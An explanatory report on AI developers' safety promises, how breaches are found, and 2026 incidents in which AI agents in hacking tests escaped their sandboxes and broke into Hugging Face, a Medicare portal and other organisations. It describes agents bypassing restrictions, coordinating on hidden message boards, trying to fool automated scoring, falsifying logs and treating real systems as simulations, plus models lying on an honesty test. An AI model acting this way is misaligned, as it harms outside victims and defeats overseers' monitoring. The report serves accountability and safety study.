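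Another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, pointed out the discrepancy soon after the release, in a post called *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI had not replied when AI Lab Watch republished the post a week later. AI Lab Watch also dismissed the threshold itself, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developers don't want. If that is right, xAI's clear breach of its own rule is little evidence of how dangerous the model was.

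xAI's later results have been close to the line. Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but the threshold is a limit on lying, so a model that was honest only 49% of the time might have exceeded it. xAI reported a dishonesty rate for Grok Code Fast 1, and in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) it defines its measure as the rate at which the model lies. The 49% is therefore almost certainly the share of lies. On that reading, xAI met its threshold by one percentage point, with a model that lied on nearly half of the questions.

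xAI also has a lot of control over whether it passes, because it can choose the setting and alter the test. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The framework does not specify which setting counts. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a modified version of MASK.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

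OpenAI and The Midas Project disagree about what a rule means. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

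The framework includes a table that describes the risk at each level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which means extensive use inside OpenAI. That column attaches no condition to the requirement. In the risk column, however, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its sandboxing and monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" a second capability, long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

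In the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High level. Much later in the card, it described its monitoring of the model's use inside the company. This monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not reliably stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it must justify its protections under the framework.

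OpenAI then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards for internal use. The company said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. A spokesperson told her that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks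 for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

The watchdog has the better argument on the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed. But OpenAI's reading has some support, because the safeguard is meant to address a risk that OpenAI described partly in terms of autonomy, and the column that lists it is headed "guidelines". Another clause could support either side. One "potential response" OpenAI lists for long-range autonomy is a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capability in a tracked category. This could mean every such model, or only those that have also shown autonomy.

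In its framework, OpenAI also suggests claiming "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as a way to show that it has protected against a misaligned model. It could have made this claim in a Safeguards Report, which must also cover how well the safeguards work. Instead, it treated the lack of autonomy as a reason the model didn't need the safeguards. Its evidence was limited either way, because it admitted in the card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy.

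OpenAI assumed that the model had reached High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, although it had no definitive evidence. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model lacked it. The outside tests described in the card gave mixed results. CAISI, a US government testing centre, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

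This is only a partial case of substitution, because OpenAI itself disclosed the High rating, the limits of its monitoring and its doubts about the wording. The Midas Project argued publicly that these facts amounted to a breach. Neither side could take the dispute to an independent body before the release, and California's attorney general would not tell Nolan afterwards whether there was an investigation.

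The dispute returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quotes The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were. OpenAI later identified that model as mainly a research prototype for internal use only. The disputed clause covers internal use, although OpenAI could argue that testing a prototype isn't large-scale deployment.

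Calvin and Johnston also thought that the models had reached Critical, the higher danger level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged a possible defence: the framework refers to a model that can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the break-in may not have been serious enough. But that defence covers only half of the definition, because a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Novel" and "hardened" are also open to interpretation. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report once its review was complete.

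### Gemini 3 Deep Think

The Midas Project's case against Google depends more on inference. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

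The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the watchdog asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this to suggest that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that users had access for seven days to a frontier model Google hadn't announced.

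The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove which model Deep Think was using. Neither do the scores, because a mode that spends more effort on each question can score higher with the same underlying model. Even if the model was the same, the commitment as Gallagher quotes it applies to a material increase in performance, whatever the cause, and a rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% looks material.

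Google mentioned further evaluations only when The Midas Project asked a second time. If it did carry them out, the accusation changes, because Google may have kept its promise to test the model while leaving the public unable to see the results. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened or whether Google did little testing and gave a reassuring answer.

### Ten cases and how they came to light

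Similar complaints go back to the first year of the White House commitments. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported several from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch. He found that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. He thought that most companies technically met most of the commitments, partly because the promises were so vague, and that even a bounty that left out many problems with models "arguably complies".

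People harmed by a product have also complained. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video-generating app, in the autumn of 2025. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market*, report that the company restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after an outcry from their families and an actors' union. The article does not identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke, so this case is weaker evidence of a breach than the others in the table.

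| Date | Promise | Alleged failure | Who found it | Evidence | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Reward outsiders for finding flaws | OpenAI's bounty excluded its models | Stein-Perlman | Scope of the bounty | None in Transformer; OpenAI now has a safety bounty |
| 2024 | Test whether models can copy themselves | Microsoft and Meta apparently didn't | Stein-Perlman | No sign of such tests | Meta said it tests autonomous cyber skills, a possible precursor |
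| 2024 | Red-team models before release | OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's tests into a week | An OpenAI whistleblower | Interview with the Washington Post | None in Transformer |
| Oct 2024 | Follow the Responsible Scaling Policy | Late evaluations and three other shortfalls | Anthropic | Internal review | Anthropic judged the risk minimal |
| Feb–Aug 2025 | Publish a framework by the French summit | xAI's complete version was six months late | The Midas Project | Dates and text of the documents | xAI had left thresholds for a future version |
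| Aug 2025 | Deploy only below 50% dishonesty | Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% | AI Lab Watch | Framework and model card | xAI saw no serious concern for a coding model |
| Autumn 2025 | None specified | Sora 2 made unwanted videos of real people | Families and an actors' union | Videos in circulation | OpenAI tightened its rules |
| Feb 2026 | Protect against misalignment at High cyber capability | OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | Framework and system card | OpenAI said the rule also required autonomy |
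| Feb 2026 | Re-evaluate after a material improvement | Google published no new tests for Deep Think | The Midas Project | Scores, release dates and Google's replies | Google said it had done further tests |
| July 2026 | Halt development at Critical | OpenAI's models may have crossed the threshold | Encode, The Midas Project and others | Framework and OpenAI's account of a break-in | OpenAI gave Nolan no direct answer |

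In six of the ten cases, outsiders worked mainly from what a company had published or failed to publish. In another, the July 2026 case, they compared a published rule with an incident that OpenAI had disclosed. One case came from a leak, one from people who objected to a product's effects, and one from the company itself. These proportions don't show how often each method works, because the table relies heavily on two watchdogs that specialise in reading documents and probably understates leaks to reporters.

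A leak can reveal things that comparing documents would not. The whistleblower who described the GPT-4o tests told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The system card showed the test results but gave no sign of this rush. More than a year later, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in California claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Ortutay and O'Brien report that four of the seven people the lawsuits concerned had died by suicide. These allegations are untested, but they illustrate how much later evidence of harm to users can emerge than a leak or a system card.

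None of the ten cases began with an outsider testing a model. Researchers often find flaws in released models, but these flaws don't usually show that a company broke a promise, because companies rarely promise flawless models. xAI's honesty threshold is unusual in this respect. MASK is a public benchmark, so an outsider with access to the model could have tried to reproduce the result, but nobody needed to because xAI had published it.

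### When a company changes its own rules

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which it published in February 2026. Nobody had to uncover the change, since the new version was public, but The Midas Project drew attention to the removal.

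Anthropic had serious reasons for changing its policy. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding those capabilities would force a company to stop while its competitors carried on, everyone who runs or interprets the tests has a reason to prefer not to find them. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But the pressure is most dangerous when results are uncertain, as Anthropic's were for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month. A strict promise could then lead to less honest testing, which would make everyone less safe.

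Anthropic's other reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might build the same capabilities anyway, and Anthropic would have less influence over how they used them. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two critics of such policies, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard the policies when they became inconvenient. Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because its requirements were wrong.

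These reasons explain the change but don't justify every part of it. The pressure Karnofsky described arises because Anthropic judges its own models. The company could have kept its promise to pause and asked an independent body to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have protected the tests from commercial pressure, but it wouldn't have solved the problem of competitors. The rewritten policy gives outsiders more to read, including regular Risk Reports, but it drops the strict rule they could have used to judge the company.

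Anthropic had already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. This left its more detailed and ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy without legal force. Gallagher describes the legally binding framework as much thinner than that policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them, and calls it "vague and discretionary".

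She sees this as an attempt to minimise Anthropic's commitments under the law. The documents are consistent with that motive but don't prove it. When a law penalises companies for departing from their published plans, any careful lawyer will advise them to put less in the binding plan. If Anthropic had used a single document for both purposes, it might have removed the ambitious promises altogether. Either way, an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework would learn little about whether it had kept its stronger promises.

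Other companies have also left themselves room to change their commitments. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk and noted this in a change log. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. If it does so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it might revise its strictest promise before that promise ever applied. In a framework dated 30 June, xAI (2026) likewise expects "significant changes" as its models become more capable.

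Companies should be able to correct rules that turn out badly, and an announced change is more honest than a hidden breach. The GPT-5.3-Codex case falls between the two. OpenAI reported on a model that didn't satisfy the plain wording of one of the company's rules, and in the same document explained what it had meant by the rule. It promised to clarify the wording later. The documents don't show whether OpenAI had always understood the rule that way or settled on the interpretation when it needed one.

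### Failures that never become public

Despite what the table might suggest, companies do look for and report some of their own lapses, as Anthropic did with its four shortfalls in 2024. The changelog of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records that the company corrected its results for MASK and three other evaluations five days after the card's original date. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the most damaging sentence, about inadequate monitoring, came from OpenAI itself.

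What companies publish is probably a small and unrepresentative part of what they find. OpenAI promises in its framework to investigate possible violations and correct those it confirms, but it does not promise in that clause to publish them. xAI says it will regularly review its compliance with its framework, and lists this among the types of information it "may publish". Anthropic can also choose whether to make a confirmed breach public. A company can therefore find a failure, fix it and keep it private without breaking any of these rules.

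This makes the public record a poor guide to who finds most failures. The table below compares two imaginary companies, each with 100 failures. For simplicity, outsiders find only failures staff missed, and they publish everything they find.

| | Diligent company | Negligent company |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by staff | 70 | 10 |
| Of these, published by the company | 7 | 7 |
| Failures found by outsiders | 10 | 10 |
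| Failures in the public record | 17 | 17 |
| Outsiders' share of the public record | 59% | 59% |
| Outsiders' share of all failures found | 12.5% | 50% |
| Failures that nobody found | 20 | 80 |

In both cases, the public sees 17 failures, 10 of which outsiders found. But the diligent company's staff found 70 failures and published 10% of them, while the negligent company's staff found 10 and published 70%. The negligent company is therefore more open about what it finds. To tell the two apart, the public would need to know how many failures each company had kept private.

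The record also overrepresents companies that make precise promises and publish their results. AI Lab Watch could show that xAI had missed its threshold because xAI had committed to a number and then reported a worse one. If xAI had promised to keep dishonesty "appropriately low", or had left the MASK result out of the model card, critics would have found it much harder to show that the same model broke a promise. Companies can stay out of a table of broken promises by keeping their promises more carefully, but also by making them vaguer or publishing less.

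## Who noticed when AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents got into several organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that pursues a task by taking its own actions, such as running programs or using websites. The best-documented cases began in tests of how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could hack. A break-in can leave traces with both the victim and the developer, so either could have noticed.

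### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers 9 to 13 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other parties' infrastructure.

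In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that its monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The monitoring uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. By the time it published this, the company had worked out that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model they were using. It had also fixed the weakness, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.

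OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own research systems. Staff traced it to a hacking test but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that an attacker had taken two of the credentials and that it had already replaced those two. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating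 the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

In *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Axios credited Hugging Face with catching the intrusion. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it reported that OpenAI had signs of trouble long before Hugging Face did. The primary reports support both accounts: Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, and OpenAI was the first to notice that its agents were escaping their restrictions.

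### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw three sets of warning signs before the July attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and gain internet access it should not have had. On the same day, other agents used Hugging Face users' credentials to write files to the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the attack, which began 46 days later.

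On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the agents using an internal software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed that service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board.

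OpenAI's monitoring had therefore worked at least twice, and its staff had understood much of what they saw. The leaders responsible for incident response had the power to stop the tests, but OpenAI writes that in early July they did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance. Some of their colleagues had known about it since May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

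It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have found the break-in without Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI would have received it even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. The stolen credentials would then probably have led its staff to the victim. But the alert came six days after the attack ended, and only because agents had gone on to attack OpenAI. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have investigated. Hugging Face might still have traced the server name back to OpenAI, although it had not done so by 16 July.

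The case is a weak example of outsiders finding failures in place of the developer, because OpenAI's own monitoring eventually found the problem and Hugging Face's records helped to confirm what it was. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had enough information to stop the tests before there was a victim.

### What METR and Redwood examined

Three outside researchers published a report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR.

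The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of that effort. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents trying to defeat the scoring. Both OpenAI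 and Wijk's team blame tasks that the agents probably could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

The investigation does not establish who noticed first, because it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also set the dates it covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower range, starting on 7 July, and almost all the transcripts came from that period. The public therefore knows about the May and June warnings almost entirely from OpenAI. The warnings embarrass the company, so it had little reason to invent them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it left any out.

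Wijk and colleagues disclosed other limits on their independence. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledged that some editorial decisions reflected a worry that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

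The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They couldn't read them all themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

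OpenAI deserves credit for letting the outside researchers see so much. When they pointed out gaps in the first sets of transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. The review began on 23 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests that day after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins, and on 27 July it told the affected organisations and its testing partner.

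The public learned of the break-ins on 30 July from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three Claude models had each gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's systems, the earliest in April. They had reached the internet through a testing environment that another company had misconfigured, and had treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

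Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. If each of the three break-ins took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. To find such rare events, a company has to search all its records, which in practice means automating most of the reading.

But the records were clear enough once Anthropic looked at them. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's description of one model's reasoning. The model recognised that its next action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A reviewer who read that reasoning in April or May would have had good reason to check whether the environment was real.

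The earliest break-in went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic didn't start looking until two days after a competitor's announcement. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. On this evidence, the office is right that the company's routine monitoring had failed, though a later audit might have found the incidents.

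The victims would not have reliably noticed the break-ins themselves. According to The State of AI, an online publication, Anthropic says that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything wrong. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, may be unusually good at detecting such attacks.

Anthropic's employees used the company's own records to find the break-ins by its AI agents, and Anthropic then published the results. No outside researcher or reporter had found them, and OpenAI didn't know about them. But Anthropic might not have searched if OpenAI hadn't disclosed a failure of its own, so the case is hard to classify as found by either insiders or outsiders. Publishing an incident can therefore help uncover others that the publisher has never heard of.

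On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, publicly reported a further incident. The institute, which could observe the test directly, said that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the fault lay in the model's behaviour, not in a failed barrier.

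### Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

Meta issued a statement on 5 August, fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing is consistent with Meta checking its records after reading about OpenAI, but doesn't prove that this is what happened.

Google's case dated from May, and the company confirmed it in September after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. This is the reverse of what happened at Anthropic. The newspaper may also have alerted Google to the failure, but if Google's staff already knew, the reporters only made it public and did not discover it for the company.

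The fifth developer case also involves OpenAI. On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the entry in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August does not mention the portal. OpenAI may have learned of the entry only in the last days of August, or may have considered it unrelated to the report's subject, Hugging Face. The period OpenAI set for METR and Redwood also began eight days too late to include the entry. Someone who read both reports on the day they came out could have understood the July attack thoroughly without learning that an agent had entered a government health portal in June.

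### How long did each step take?

The table divides each delay into the time the developer took to discover the incident, the time it then took to tell the victim, and the time from that notice to publication. Where only the month of an event is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible intervals. A dash means the interval can't be calculated from these dates.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice of the victim | Notice to publication | Total |
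|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | 10 days |
| Earliest of three break-ins (Anthropic) | 85–114 days | 3 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
| Events of May (Google) | – | – | – | 93–152 days, to Google's confirmation |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | – | 84 days, to notice |

For Hugging Face, the count runs from the first intrusion into its production systems on 11 July to OpenAI's discovery of the connection on 20 July. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion within five days.

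The Medicare total of 84 days runs from 18 June to 10 September. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days after 18 June. It then knew for 10 to 40 days while the Australian government did not.

This second delay is harder to excuse. A company may miss an incident because its monitoring is poor or the traces are faint, but once it knows, it can warn the victim the same day, as OpenAI did in July when it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. The company may have reasons to wait, such as confirming that the agent got in or finding the right official to tell. But a provisional warning is usually better than a complete report several weeks later, because the victim can start checking its systems and changing passwords while the developer is still investigating.

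Anthropic, by contrast, took about three months to notice the first break-in, but then only three days to inform the victims and another three to inform the public. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly after discovery would have made little difference in this case.

The table also leaves out undiscovered incidents, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Not all of these involved break-ins. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and study their training data.

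### What the companies changed

OpenAI's main change is to monitor more of its agents' actions and reasoning. It already had automated systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had used them mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents. It now also monitors the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security.

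OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

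The new rule about pausing tests may matter more than the extra monitoring. On 27 June, responders knew that an alert was genuine, yet the test continued. Under the new rule, they should have paused it. OpenAI is also writing a protocol that sets out who must be told about misbehaving agents, who may stop or restart the work, and who arranges to notify affected parties. The protocol addresses the failure of early July, when the tests resumed although important information had not reached the people in charge.

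OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the attack, so detecting the same attack is a fairly easy test. The agents had also tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors check. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from those the investigators received.

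Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring, stronger barriers around its tests and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was also moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, introducing rules for outside testers and planning an independent review with METR.

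Real-time monitoring would address the three months when nobody read the relevant transcripts. The rules for outside testers address the badly configured environment, which Anthropic had relied on another company to set up. Neither measure makes the models less likely to attack a real system when they reach one.

Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the same behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. It still has difficulty identifying the most worrying behaviour before release, and says improving its monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

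## Which promises can be checked from outside?

Whether outsiders discover a broken promise depends largely on who holds the evidence. Anyone can notice when a company publishes its safety framework late. But if a company promised to guard its model weights and then protected them badly, outsiders would probably not find out unless someone stole the weights.

| Promise | Example | What an outsider can do | Difficulty |
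|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | A safety framework by the date of a summit | Look for it, read it and check the date | Easy |
| Make a released model behave in a certain way | Lying on fewer than half the questions in a public test | Run the test | Possible with access and skill |
| Test a model properly before release | Tests that draw out everything the model can do | Judge the methods the company describes | Hard |
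| Do something inside the company | Protecting weights, controlling internal use of models, reserving computing for safety research | Read the company's own account | Close to impossible without inside evidence |

Even checking whether a company has published a document can go wrong, because a critic may miss one that exists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Six supplied no information, so the researchers searched for it themselves and had an AI agent do the same search. For the average company, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators and missed material they had found on eight.

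Checking a released model takes more skill, but it can correct a company's own results. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's results had not shown. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and note that SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

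Outsiders usually test a model with its safeguards on, so they may learn little about what it could do without them. They also may not know which version they are testing. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire model versions.

Outsiders find it even harder to judge whether a company's internal test was good enough. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch found an example in 2025. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one Claude model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 with the older model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap this explained.

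Outsiders know least about what happens inside a company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that policymakers and other outsiders can't give informed advice on the internal use of models without knowing what that use is. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI's internal safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had described them.

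To check a company's promise to give a tenth of its computing to safety research, an outsider would need to know how much computing the company had and how managers divided it between teams. Wan and colleagues asked companies how they allocate computing among the teams that build and release their models. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on this indicator and on all eight others about computing.

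### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check all eight of the 2023 commitments for the 16 companies that eventually signed them. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

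Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. They did not use leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every point. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

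The mean score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. On protecting model weights, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The body of the paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit 17%.

This does not show that 11 companies broke their promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and they have good reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. Some hardly develop models and may have few weights to protect.

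High scores can mislead too. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies without image or sound models got the full score. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

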